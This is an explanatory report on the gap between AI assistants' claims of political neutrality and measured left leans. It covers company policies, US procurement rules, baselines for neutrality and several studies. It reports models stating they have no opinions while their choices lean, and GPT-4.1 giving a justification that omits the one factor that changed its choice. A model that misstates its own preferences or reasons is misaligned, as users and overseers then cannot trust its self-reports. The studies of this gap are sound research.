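# Stated neutrality and measured bias in AI assistants, and how to test for the gap

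## What do assistants claim about their neutrality, and what is a lean?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer many questions about politics, including whether to raise taxes, restrict abortion or admit more immigrants. Their developers say the answers should not favour a side. Researchers and journalists who test the answers often find that they do, most often the left in the American sense. Whether the promise and the findings can both hold depends on exactly what the companies promised and what the testers counted as favouring a side.

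### From language model to assistant

An assistant runs on a language model, a program that calculates which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. It produces an answer by repeating this step, adding one piece at a time. Developers build the model by having it predict the next piece across an enormous body of text and adjusting its billions of internal numbers to improve the predictions. At the end of this stage, the model has no settled way of answering questions and can continue a socialist pamphlet about as readily as a libertarian one.

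An assistant's manner comes from further training. In one method, human feedback, people compare answers to the same request and mark the better one, and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like those people preferred. These choices can reflect the tastes of the raters and of whoever wrote their instructions, as well as the quality of the answers, which is one way a model could acquire a political slant that nobody intended. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes another method, character training, in which the company writes down a set of traits and rewards the model for responses that come closer to them.

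A model's answers also depend on its system prompt, a set of instructions that it receives before the conversation starts and that users often never see. The system prompt doesn't change the model's internal numbers, and whoever runs the service can rewrite it at any time. Anthropic includes instructions on political even-handedness there too, and reports that they can make a substantial difference to Claude's answers, though the method is not foolproof. Outside developers who build products on a model through its programming interface (API) usually write their own system prompt. So two people who both say they tested "Claude" may have tested it with different system prompts.

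### What the companies promise

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) opens with the line "ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction". Three months earlier, OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) had used a milder phrase, "objective by default". The company gives more detail in its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI says the assistant must never steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", and it counts selective emphasis, omitting viewpoints and refusing to discuss controversial topics as forms of steering. If a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, the assistant should generally set out laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance.

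OpenAI makes exceptions to this promise that matter to anyone testing it. On genocide or slavery, the assistant should state plainly that these are wrong. On factual questions, it should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. Where a topic has several sides, it should give the best argument for each, but allot attention "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". If one side of an argument about energy policy has better evidence, OpenAI wants that side to get more room, so a tester who counted sentences per side would record a lean in a model that had behaved as intended. OpenAI also doesn't specify whose acceptance counts, and the proportions would be quite different for American voters, economists and the population of the world.

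Objectivity is also only a default, which users and developers may override. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer instructs the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, the practice of favouring under-represented groups in hiring or admissions. OpenAI concedes that the user may not know about the instruction. For the company's own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, however, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) points to a commitment never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity.

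In the same post, OpenAI describes the Spec as a target, and "not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly today". It usually writes the Spec for a point from the present to three months ahead. It says models can fall short because training can lag behind the text, accidentally teach the opposite, or fail to cover every situation, and because a model can behave well in training for reasons that do not carry over to new cases. Even the Spec's flat opening line uses "shouldn't", which states a goal rather than a fact. A measured lean would therefore not show that OpenAI had broken a promise.

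OpenAI also makes the factual claim that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias. That figure is a share of all responses, including recipes and computer code, and OpenAI attributes it partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions. The evaluation method covers text answers, started with American English and excludes answers that draw on web search. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record two revisions to the Spec since October 2025, in December 2025 and August 2026. The company says they mainly concern teenage users, false premises and the assistant's account of its own abilities, along with smaller edits.

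Anthropic's promise sounds much more like equal time. It wants Claude to treat opposing political viewpoints with "equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". Claude should not volunteer political opinions, should prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and should make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. Anthropic judges this last skill by the Ideological Turing Test, which a description of one side's views passes if people on that side would recognise and support it. Some of the first-person traits that Anthropic wrote for Claude's character training go further. In one, the model tries to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". In another, it withholds personal opinions on abortion, gun control and immigration.

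Anthropic also qualifies its aims. It says Claude should provide the best case for "most" viewpoints, and should try to represent several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. A person or training process has to decide where consensus is lacking, and that decision could be slanted without the slant showing in the tone of an answer. The largest exception is in a footnote, which says the aims apply to Anthropic's own platforms. Customers who use the API need not follow them and may configure Claude to reflect their own values, within the company's usage policy. Under these terms, a magazine with strong political views could offer its readers a Claude that shares them.

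Anthropic had been training models on such traits since early 2024, well before the Trump administration took office, so it would be a mistake to read all this as a response to the administration, despite the timing. Fortune corrected its article on this point, Roytburg (2025), *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating*. The article described the political pressure around Anthropic's post, including an accusation by David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, that the company was pushing liberal ideology.

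### What the model replies about itself

Users also see claims of neutrality in the assistant's own replies. For example, OpenAI's Model Spec includes an approved reply, written by staff as an illustration, to the question "Do you believe in affirmative action?" The reply begins "I don't have any opinions on that" and offers to present varying perspectives. A second approved reply calls the topic complex and gives each side a short paragraph.

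If a developer asks for an assistant that opposes affirmative action, the approved reply to the same question becomes "No", with reasons, and OpenAI marks "I don't have any opinions on that" as a violation. Because the same model's denial is right or wrong depending on its instructions, it is hard to see the denial as the result of self-examination. The denial follows a company rule, and producing it is evidence that the training worked on that sort of question. It doesn't show how the model would write two opposing essays on gun control.

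The Spec also covers users who demand that the assistant pick a side in a debate. In OpenAI's approved reply, the assistant flips an imaginary coin and answers "YES". If that reply is taken literally, an answer given under such pressure should carry no information about the model's politics, which is a problem for tests that rely on forcing the model to choose.

### What the US government demands

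On July 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI*, which made neutrality a condition of selling language models to American federal agencies. The order sets two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual requests truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

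Two features of this wording matter for measurement. First, it prohibits developers only from introducing a slant intentionally. A slant that came from the training text or raters' preferences would not obviously violate that prohibition, though the model might still fail to be a neutral tool. Second, the only dogma Trump named belongs to one political side. Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, omitted that example when he restated the principle for agencies that December.

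Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, turned the order into procurement rules. New contracts for language models must require compliance with the two principles, and agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procedures. The rules apply to what agencies buy, not to the assistants that the public uses. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encourages agencies to apply the rules there where practicable. The rules lapse after two years unless the office decides otherwise. At a minimum, an agency must request the vendor's acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model and its evaluations, guidance for users, and a channel for complaints about outputs that violate the principles. Agencies can also ask for the vendor's own bias tests, and Vought gives the example of a test with pairs of prompts on political topics.

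Vought did not set a score that a model must reach or a test that it must pass. The vendor can choose the method and run it. Hickok (2026), writing for the legal site Lawfare, objected to this self-evaluation and to the weak scrutiny of contracts already in force. I think the first objection matters more for measurement, because choosing the test lets a vendor decide what counts as neutral.

By late 2026, two large buyers had taken different approaches. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, issued a contract clause effective October 19. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the agency mostly dropped the term "unbiased AI principles" after commenters objected to it, and removed the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer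 factual requests accurately and objectively. The government may run its own automated assessments for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend use of the model at any time. Contractors must report any change that materially increases bias in the output within seven days.

The Pentagon kept the original language. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported on an October 20 memo from John Tenaglia, the department's head of contracting policy, telling acquisition leaders that they must comply with the White House directives. He attached templates for solicitations and for enforcing the principles, which the services may adapt to the risk of each purchase. A company that sells the same model to both buyers must therefore make a reasonable effort at neutrality under one contract and may have to achieve it under the other.

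### What counts as a lean

No one can check these promises or demands without first deciding what neutral output would look like. Anthropic acknowledges that "There is no agreed-upon definition of political bias". In this report, a *lean* is a systematic difference in a model's output that favours one side of contested questions, measured against a named baseline. The baseline is whatever the tester counts as "no lean", such as the midpoint of a scale, the opinions of a particular public, or equal treatment of two opposing requests.

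How far a model appears to lean depends on the baseline and the kind of test. Suppose a tester asks a model the same question about raising the minimum wage 100 times, and 70 of the answers favour a rise. Measured against an even split, the model leans left by 20 percentage points. Measured against a public in which 70 percent want a rise, it does not lean at all, and if 80 percent want one, it is 10 points to the right of the public. The tester could instead request one essay for the rise and one against, and compare their quality. On that test the model might show no lean, whatever it had answered before.

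A lean must be systematic. A single screenshot of an outrageous answer doesn't show one, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. A lean is also narrower than what companies call bias. OpenAI counts it as bias when a model voices political opinions as its own or amplifies the slant of the user's question. A model that flattered liberals and conservatives equally would do badly by that standard, even though it leaned neither way.

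Five more terms recur in the tests. In a forced choice, the model must pick one of the listed answers and may not abstain or explain. A free-form answer is a reply in the model's own words, like those users normally receive. In a refusal, the model declines the request, and in a hedge, it answers without taking a side. The grader is the person or model that scores an answer for balance or lean.

In November 2025, Anthropic published a test built on pairs of opposing requests, in which its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 percent for even-handedness and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89 percent. A Washington Post audit of models from the same companies found mostly left-leaning answers. These results seem to conflict, because a model that treats both sides alike should not consistently favor one.

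## Can equal treatment of both sides still produce a lean?

A model can treat both sides alike and still favour one, because writing for each side and choosing between them are separate tasks. Suppose a tester lists 100 contested issues, each with a left option and a right option, and asks a model to write an essay in favour of each option. Readers find every pair of essays equally good. The tester then requires the model to choose the better option on each issue, and it chooses the left one on 70. The model wrote equally well for both sides, but its choices lean left by 20 percentage points compared with an even split. People often do the same. A debating coach who has always voted for one party may train both teams equally well.

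### What can be neutral

Political philosophers have argued about a similar problem for decades. Liberal neutrality is the view that a state should not take sides among its citizens' ideas of what makes a life worth living. Gaus writes in *Liberal Neutrality* that most of his colleagues seem to know whether they are for or against it, although "there is considerable confusion about what 'it' is".

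Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* (2012) divides government action into intentions, policies and effects. A state violates neutrality of aim when it adopts a policy to make one conception of the good more or less successful. Neutrality of justification, which is closely related, requires that the state's fundamental reason for a policy not include a judgement about the value of a particular conception. A state violates neutrality of effects when its policy makes one conception more successful, relative to some baseline, and it does nothing to offset this for the rivals. Patten adds neutrality of treatment, which requires policies to accommodate rival conceptions equally, even if the results differ.

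Patten thinks the older ideas fail on ordinary cases. Legislators might establish a church because they expect it to make the state more stable, with no view on whether its teachings are true. Their aim is neutral, but members of other churches would hardly call the policy neutral. Neutrality of effects is too strict, because almost no policy meets it. Even basic liberties make it harder for boring and unpopular ways of life to survive, a point Patten takes from Will Kymlicka and Richard Arneson. The liberal philosopher John Rawls gave up neutrality of effect as impracticable. To illustrate neutrality of treatment, Patten imagines a public field that any group may book for any team sport. If the town has many softball players and only a handful of cricketers, the rule treats both sports alike but helps softball far more, because the cricketers will never have enough players for a proper game.

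An assistant's aim is whatever its developer intended. A company that wanted only to please customers might reward the answers its raters liked and end up with a left-leaning model because the raters leaned left. Few conservatives would call that model neutral, even though the company's aim was. President Trump's order on "woke AI" is in that respect a rule about aim, because it forbids developers to encode partisan judgments intentionally.

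The developer only partly controls a model's effects on users' opinions and public debate. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* points out that these effects also depend on how people use chatbots and what they ask. If nine in ten people who want an essay on gun control want one in favour, a model that serves everyone equally well will write nine essays in favour for every one against. An observer who counted the essays would record a large lean because most users asked for the same side.

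Treatment is what the model does with the requests it receives, and a tester can observe it directly. Patten describes three ways for a state to treat groups equally. The state can stay out of the matter, as an assistant could by declining all political requests. It can stick to services that everybody uses, such as a fire brigade, as an assistant could by proofreading anyone's speech and telling anyone how to register to vote. Or it can help each group in its own way, with a skating rink for some and squash courts for others, as an assistant could by writing the best case for each side. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, most defenders of state neutrality would rather the state not promote controversial ideals at all. Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly taken the opposite approach and promise to help everyone.

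A forced choice is harder to classify. Patten's critics point to crucifixes in Italian courtrooms, which don't stop anyone from living as they wish but still show state support for one faith. The model in the example is somewhat similar. It will write a good conservative essay for any user, but when asked for a verdict, it usually gives the left's. If users also ask for verdicts, anyone who promises to treat both sides equally has to specify whether the promise covers verdicts.

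### Five baselines for the same answers

The 20-point lean also depends on using an even split as the baseline. If a majority of the public favours the left option on 60 of the 100 issues, the same answers are only 10 points left of the public. The table compares five baselines, using two more invented figures for the parties.

| Baseline | The model has no lean if | What the tester assumes | Result for 70 left choices |
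|---|---|---|---|
| Scale midpoint | it picks the left option on 50 issues | the list of issues is balanced | 20 points left |
| Public opinion | it picks the left option as often as the majority does | this is the right public, and majorities are a fair standard | 10 points left |
| Party positions | it stands halfway between the two main parties | the parties mark the ends of the reasonable range | 15 points left, if one party backs the left option on 90 issues and the other on 20 |
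| Expert consensus | it follows experts where they agree and splits evenly elsewhere | experts agree because of evidence and not shared values | depends on which issues the experts have settled |
| Equal treatment | opposing requests get equally good answers | the requests are comparable | none |

The midpoint depends heavily on who wrote the list of issues. Suppose a model chooses the left option on 70 of 100 issues. If the tester adds 20 issues on which nearly everyone, including the model, prefers the left option, its share of left choices rises to 75 percent with no change in the model. A score of exactly 50 percent can also mislead. A model that took the left option on 50 economic issues and the right option on 50 social ones would get that score, even though a libertarian would disagree with it on every issue.

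Even an exact midpoint between two sides would be somebody's position. Iwasa (2010) shows this with a numerical example in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*. Two people want a state to supply some good, one at a level of −4 and the other at 6. The state can be neutral between them by supplying 1, which is equally far from both. But if a third person, the equivalent of a political centrist, wants exactly 1, then supplying 1 gives this person everything he wants, and no level is equally distant from all three.

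Comparing a model with public opinion avoids the problem of the artificial middle, but the net difference doesn't show how often the two disagree. The 10-point gap could come from only 10 disagreements, or from 70 if the model is to the left of the public on 40 issues and to the right of it on 30. A model that always sided with the majority would show no lean, even though it never gave the minority's answer. Party positions have the further disadvantage of changing over time. Leading Republicans used to favour free trade, but under Trump the party came to favour tariffs, so a model that opposed tariffs throughout would have moved to the left of the party without changing its answer.

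Accounting for expert consensus can make a measured lean disappear or grow. Suppose a model picks the left option on 70 of 100 issues, which is 20 points above an even split. If experts agree on 50 of those issues, siding with the left on 45 and the right on 5, and the model follows them, then it picked the left option on 25 of the other 50 and shows no lean on the issues the experts left open. If experts instead agree on only 20 issues, ten each way, and the model follows them, then it picked the left option on 60 of the remaining 80, or 75 percent. Its lean on the open issues is then 25 points.

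Unlike all of these, equal treatment needs no outside standard of opinion, because the tester compares the model's answers with each other. But someone still has to decide which views deserve to be included. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit in which language models graded encyclopedia articles for neutrality, used a definition inspired by Wikipedia's policy. Under that definition, a neutral article presents all significant viewpoints "fairly and proportionally" and avoids exaggerating fringe views, so a view with few supporters should get less space rather than equal space. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) leaves the decision to human evaluators, but they may approve of answers because they are pleasant or vague rather than because they are fair.

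### Accuracy against balance

If the evidence on an issue favours one side, an assistant that reports it accurately will favour that side too. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested whether training for truth would by itself produce a lean. They studied reward models, which are programs that score text. Developers use these scores in human-feedback training to decide which answers to reinforce. Three existing reward models, trained by other developers on human preferences, all gave higher scores to left-leaning statements.

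Fulay and colleagues then trained new reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets: science questions, Wikipedia facts about people and things, questions that language models tend to answer falsely, and obvious facts and falsehoods they generated with GPT-4 and Gemini. They tested the models on 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one statement from the left and one from the right on the same topic. In 11 of 12 combinations of model size and training dataset, the left's statements scored higher on average. Larger models usually leaned further left.

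The researchers checked whether political content or writing style could explain the lean. Political material made up about 2 percent of one collection and less than 1 percent of each of the others, and they removed it before training. Style could matter if, for example, false statements and right-leaning ones both used "not" more often, because a model might then score right-leaning statements lower for their wording. A much simpler program that used only three-word sequences showed a similar lean on the generated facts, so style may explain that part of the result. Style did not explain the lean in the other three collections, and the cause remained unknown.

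The breakdown by topic fits badly with the idea that the truth leans left. On taxes and the death penalty, the truth-trained models preferred the right's statements. Their preference for the left was about three and a half times as large on labour unions as on climate change, although the scientific consensus on climate is far stronger than any consensus on unions. Something besides accuracy probably influenced the models' preferences, and Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have learned quirks of the datasets instead of truth. The models were also small, with at most 6.9 billion parameters, and the study measured the lean in reward models' scores rather than in an assistant's answers.

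Trump's 2025 order has since made the conflict between truth and balance a matter of policy by requiring both. That autumn, Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with political questionnaires and found that the mainstream ones, when they answered, still mostly leaned left. The lean had therefore persisted beyond the 2024 models, but the test could not show whether training for truth contributed to it.

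Accuracy is only a partial defence, because value questions remain after the facts are settled. Suppose economists established beyond doubt that a higher minimum wage would raise the pay of a million workers and put 50,000 others out of work. Whether the rise is worthwhile depends on how much weight each group should get, which further study of the labour market can't settle. A model that reports both figures is accurate, but if it also recommends the rise, it adds a value judgement. If it makes such judgements in the same direction across many issues, it leans. A model that presented the job losses as doubtful to keep the two sides level would be balanced but inaccurate.

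### Is full neutrality impossible?

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that no assistant can be fully neutral. Defending neutrality already means affirming values such as tolerance, which some political movements reject. Moderation is itself a position, and inaction favours whichever side is stronger. Nobody could verify complete neutrality either, because intentions are hidden and consequences uncertain. They also argue that training data and raters may be biased, and that a model that was neutral on average could still give a slanted answer in a particular case.

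Iwasa defends an older version of the argument about inaction, from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Uruguay had no dealings with either side in the war between Somalia and Ethiopia. Suppose it could have supplied something useful to both armies, but only one was short of it. Uruguay stayed neutral in the ordinary sense by sending nothing, but it took a side if withholding help counts as hindering. An assistant that declines to discuss a ballot measure is in much the same position when only one campaign can afford advertising.

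Fisher and colleagues still propose eight techniques for approximating neutrality, including refusal, presenting all reasonable viewpoints, labelling a slanted answer as slanted, and encouraging a market of differently biased systems. Some of the techniques conflict. For example, a model answers every user alike under "uniform neutrality" but mirrors each user's own politics under "reflective neutrality".

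To test the idea, the researchers also had to make political decisions of their own. They chose the technique they considered right for each type of question, such as a plain answer on universal rights and several viewpoints on political opinions. OpenAI's GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in 99.3 percent of its answers on political opinions. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same in 68.8 percent of its answers on universal rights, where the researchers counted this as needless hedging. Both models are now old, and GPT-4o's high marks deserve some caution because it labelled all the answers, including its own, and a small check by human annotators found 75 percent agreement.

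Fisher and colleagues cite Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Iwasa, however, reads Raz as denying that a state can even approximate neutrality, because different baselines lead to conflicting judgments and there are no rational grounds for preferring one. The example of the 100 issues suggests a way to reconcile them. If a developer brings the model down from 70 left choices to 60, it gets closer to both the midpoint and the public, but a further drop to 50 brings it closer to the midpoint while moving it 10 points away from the public. Often, then, it makes sense to call one model more neutral than another only after someone has fixed the baseline.

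A company can answer the impossibility argument by promising much less than full neutrality. Patten treats neutrality as a "downstream" value, which people adopt in a limited domain for reasons that need not be neutral themselves. The United States might stay neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway to keep its friendship with Sweden. Its motive is partial, but it is still neutral between the two. In the same way, a company can be committed to tolerance, refuse to treat slavery as open to debate, and still have its model write equally well for both sides on gun control. Fisher and colleagues similarly concede that neutrality of justification may be possible for those who accept that it rests on values such as tolerance. Their point about single slanted answers doesn't undermine the smaller promise either, since a lean is by definition systematic.

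A published promise also helps with Uruguay's problem. The legal philosopher Wojciech Sadurski replied to Raz that neutrality depends on what the parties could rationally expect from the outsider. Iwasa objects that these expectations vary with people's assumptions. That is a fair objection in the case of a war, but it is weaker when a company has written down what its assistant will do for everyone.

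The smaller promise still lacks a good measure of "equally". Patten concedes that his view needs a way to compare what the state puts in without simply comparing what comes out. A philanthropist can do this by giving two projects the same sum of money, but essays have no equivalent unit. Word counts are easy to compare but are a poor measure of quality. If graders judge quality by how many readers an essay persuades, they are measuring effects again, and the essay for the less popular side would have to be better written to get the same mark.

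### Which claims a measured lean refutes

The 70 left choices would refute the claim that a model favours neither side when it has to choose, if the right baseline is an even split or this particular public. A company could reply that its baseline was party positions or expert opinion, but that reply would be much more convincing if the company had named the baseline before the test.

Finding a lean in a model would not disprove its developer's claim that it did not intend one. To show that the developer wanted the lean, a critic would need evidence such as its instructions to raters, its training documents or its system prompts. A company that discovers the lean and releases the model anyway has tolerated it, which may deserve criticism but is different from intending it. The finding also would not disprove the claim that the model treats both sides alike when writing essays. That claim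 would be false if the conservative essays were shorter or more grudging, or if the model more often refused to write them.

Testing the claim that the model merely follows the evidence would require separating the issues that evidence can settle from those it can't, then counting the answers again in each group. The claim fails if the lean persists on the issues evidence can't settle, or if the model departs from the evidence whenever the evidence favours the right. Showing whether the model has moved public opinion to the left would also require data on the people who read its answers.

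The forced choices in the example were almost certainly not fair coin flips, even though the assistant said it had no political opinions. Taken literally, that statement suggests that the choices were arbitrary, like the imaginary coin flip in OpenAI's approved reply. But a fair coin would land on the left option 70 or more times in 100 only about once in 25,000 tests.

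## Is a model's own account of its preferences reliable?

When asked about its politics, ChatGPT replies that it is a language model and has no views of its own. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) contrasts that reply with a series of tests in which ChatGPT's answers leaned left. The reply is evidence of neutrality only if a model that leans is less likely to give it. Suppose 98 of 100 even-handed models give this reply, and so do 95 of 100 models that lean. The reply then raises the odds that a model is even-handed by only about 3 percent. The real rates are probably close together too, because developers train models to produce such statements, as Anthropic did with Claude's character traits.

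### A trained sentence

Meta released Llama 3.1 8B in a base version and an Instruct version, which was trained further to be an assistant. Comparing the two shows the effect of this training. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave both versions the same 84 unfinished sentences. The base version completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people" and called abortion access "a right, not a privilege". The Instruct version described the Medicare proposal and listed arguments on both sides of abortion. The two versions gave much the same advice on how to cook a steak.

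Tam also looked inside the models. Using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, Tam had earlier found a direction in the Instruct version's internal activations that separates Republican from Democratic text. Five internal features matched partisan talking points, such as attacks on Joe Biden. These features were occasionally active in the base version while processing the 84 prompts, but never in the Instruct version. When Tam strengthened two of them, the base version wrote partisan text, while the Instruct version stayed balanced. In Tam's earlier work, however, pushing the Instruct version along the whole partisan direction could reverse the stance of its answers.

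Tam concludes that the training disconnected the model's partisan structure from its output without removing it. That structure need not be a hidden preference, because any model that can tell a Republican tweet from a Democratic one must have something like it, whatever its preferences. Tam also studied only one small model from 2024. The experiment is stronger evidence that the model's neutral manner came from the later training.

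*Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) found the same shift in three model families when it asked for a stance on politicians' posts. The share of "neutral" answers rose from 3 percent in the base version to 22 percent in the trained one for Google's Gemma, from 0 to 11 percent for Llama, and from 5 to 16 percent for Alibaba's Qwen. These percentages measure how often the models declared themselves neutral, so they can't show whether the trained models had become more neutral in anything else they wrote.

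### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists have long faced this problem with people. They distinguish stated preferences, which people report when asked, from revealed preferences, which observers infer from their choices. A shopper may say in a survey that she puts animal welfare first and then buy the cheapest eggs every week. Her answer may reflect an ideal or a wish to make a good impression, while her purchases also reflect the price.

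Researchers get a model's stated preference by asking about a general principle, such as whether pay should depend on contribution. They get its revealed preference by describing a concrete case in which the principle favours one option, without naming the principle, and recording which option the model picks. The analogy with the shopper is loose, because she pays for her eggs while the model gives up nothing by choosing either option, and both of the model's "preferences" are answers to written questions.

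Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, wrote 23 general questions about moral dilemmas, risk, fairness, reciprocity and a few other matters. They put each one to GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in ten paraphrases, and treated the share of answers backing a principle as the probability that the model would state it. Then they presented concrete scenarios that differed in one detail at a time and calculated the share of choices that followed the principle. The deviation is the absolute difference between the two shares:

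D = |P(principle | scenario) − P(principle)|

If a model backs a principle in nine of ten paraphrases but follows it in only half the scenarios, D is 0.4. D averaged 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini, and on one question about risk GPT-4.1 reversed itself completely, with a D of 1. The researchers also used Kullback–Leibler divergence, which counts a change more heavily when the general answers were nearly unanimous. By that measure, GPT-4.1 changed more than Gemini (0.70 versus 0.42).

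One of their examples also casts doubt on a model's explanations. GPT-4.1 answered that people put looks before money when they choose a partner. Playing "Peter", it picked the more attractive but lower-earning of two women. Playing "Kate", with the same looks and income as Peter, it picked the man who earned more. When asked for a justification, it cited compatibility and never mentioned gender, the only thing that had changed.

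Some of these deviations are weak evidence of inconsistency. The question about partners was about what people in general want, and someone could consistently believe that most people want looks and that Kate would want money. In another case, GPT-4.1 agreed that sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable. It steered an imaginary car into one pedestrian to spare five, but refused when the swerve would kill two. Gu and colleagues count the refusal as a deviation, but the model had endorsed sacrificing only one person.

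The averages exclude Claude because it gave no stated principle to compare with its choices in the concrete scenarios. On most kinds of general question, about 84 percent of its answers were neutral, even though the prompt demanded a choice. It did take sides in the concrete scenarios. For political neutrality, this is the study's most interesting result, because a sceptic about "I take no side" would expect an assistant to decline to name a principle and then act on one.

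### When a model may answer "it depends"

Forcing a model to choose hides whether it has a firm priority or almost no preference. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by testing 24 models on 16 values drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's published principles, including truthfulness, privacy, justice and creativity. These are general values, not party politics, so the results can't show a model's political leaning.

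To get a stated ranking, the researchers paired each value with every other one and asked the model, in five wordings, which should take priority. The values that won most often ranked highest. For the revealed ranking, they used 3,000 dilemmas in which an AI system must choose between two actions. For example, reporting a lie counts as a win for truthfulness, while letting it stand to save a life counts as a win for protection and for care. The researchers converted these wins and losses into a second ranking using Elo, the rating system used in chess.

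Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. If d is the difference between a value's positions in the two lists and n is the number of values, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. With 16 values, a correlation of 0.7 means that a value's positions in the two rankings typically differ by three to four places. At 0.2 they differ by nearly six, which is not much closer than if one list were shuffled.

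When models had to choose in both tasks, the correlation between their stated priorities and their choices in the dilemmas varied widely, and it was about 0.2 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers then let models answer "equal" or "it depends" when stating their priorities, but still made them choose in the dilemmas. Between 48 and 100 percent of the stated answers were now neutral, depending on the model. When the researchers dropped those answers and ranked the values using the rest, the correlation rose markedly across the models, reaching about 0.7 for the same Llama model. But when models could also answer neutrally in the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them fell to about zero or below.

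Llama's correlation rose even though its choices in the dilemmas stayed the same. The forced questions had apparently mixed firm priorities with nearly arbitrary picks, and the neutral option let the researchers discard the arbitrary ones. The later fall may reflect a lack of data. Some of Mistral's small models answered neutrally in nearly every dilemma, and Google's Gemma 3 4B answered "equal" in about 70 percent of them, which left few decisive choices to rank. A correlation near zero therefore may not mean that a model's choices contradict its stated preferences.

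The data don't settle whether "it depends" is an evasion or a sincere answer, partly because such answers are hard to score. Llama followed a fairly steady order of values in forced dilemmas, which could mean the answer is an evasion. But some models kept saying "it depends" even in concrete cases, as they might if they were sincere.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting each model's stated ranking into its system prompt and telling the model to follow it strictly. This didn't reliably help, and the Claude models' choices matched their stated rankings less well than before. An earlier experiment by other researchers had improved agreement by about 23 percent with three values but only about 4 percent with six. So a model doesn't necessarily follow a list of values, even when the list is in its prompt.

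### Political choices

In *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (2025), Kennedy, Imani and colleagues made a similar comparison with party politics. They call their method Socratic because a sequence of prompts draws out a leaning that the model hasn't stated. Seven small open-weight models wrote Democratic, Republican and neutral articles on 1,000 political topics. Each model then received its own articles in random order, with no indication of their source, and picked the one it preferred. All seven chose the Democratic article over the Republican one more than half the time, from 52 percent for Cohere's Command R to 76 percent for Microsoft's Phi-4.

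Models that favoured neutrality should have chosen the neutral article when the researchers offered it, but they chose it only 28 to 39 percent of the time. Llama looked nearly balanced when it had two articles to choose from, picking the Democratic one 54 percent of the time and the Republican one 46 percent. With a neutral article added, it chose the Democratic one 49 percent of the time, the neutral one 34 percent and the Republican one 17 percent, so the neutral article's share came mostly from the Republican side.

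In a separate test with socialist, capitalist and neutral articles on economic news, the models correctly identified the neutral article 68 to 85 percent of the time, but when asked for their favourite, they picked it 27 to 40 percent of the time. A model may therefore be able to describe balance accurately and still prefer slanted writing.

A model may prefer an article without preferring the party it supports. It might have written the Democratic article more fluently, or made the Republican one a caricature, and then picked the better-written article. That would still be unequal treatment, but it would differ from siding with the Democrats. Kennedy and colleagues leave open why the models chose as they did. Human readers recognised the intended slant in 75 percent of the articles they checked, but they checked only economic articles, so the political ones had no comparable check.

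The November 2026 test by Osman and colleagues comes closer to asking a model for its position. They collected 4,600 posts by about 200 politicians in 23 countries, half from governing blocs and half from the opposition. For each post, a model answered five differently worded questions about whether it supported the post, opposed it, was neutral or was not sure. It also wrote a reply to the politician and a comment to go with a repost, and another model classified the stance in each.

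The researchers examined 2,000 cases from one model, Gemma 3 12B, more closely. In 73 percent of them, at least four of the model's five declarations agreed. In those cases, the declared stance matched the stance of the model's reply 60 percent of the time and that of its comment 55 percent of the time. Across the nine models in the main test, few declarations of neutrality were consistent across all the formats. Most stable stances were support or opposition, and in the American cases most models favoured posts by Democrats.

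Grader errors account for some of the mismatch. Human checkers found that the grader had classified 31 of 35 replies and 28 of 35 comments correctly. Many of the other mismatches were mild. The researchers examined 30 inconsistent cases closely and often found a hedged stance in one format and a plain one in another, rather than support for a post in one and an attack on it in the other. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) describes a related split, between answers to a policy questionnaire and votes on real Swiss referendums.

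### Passing the explicit test

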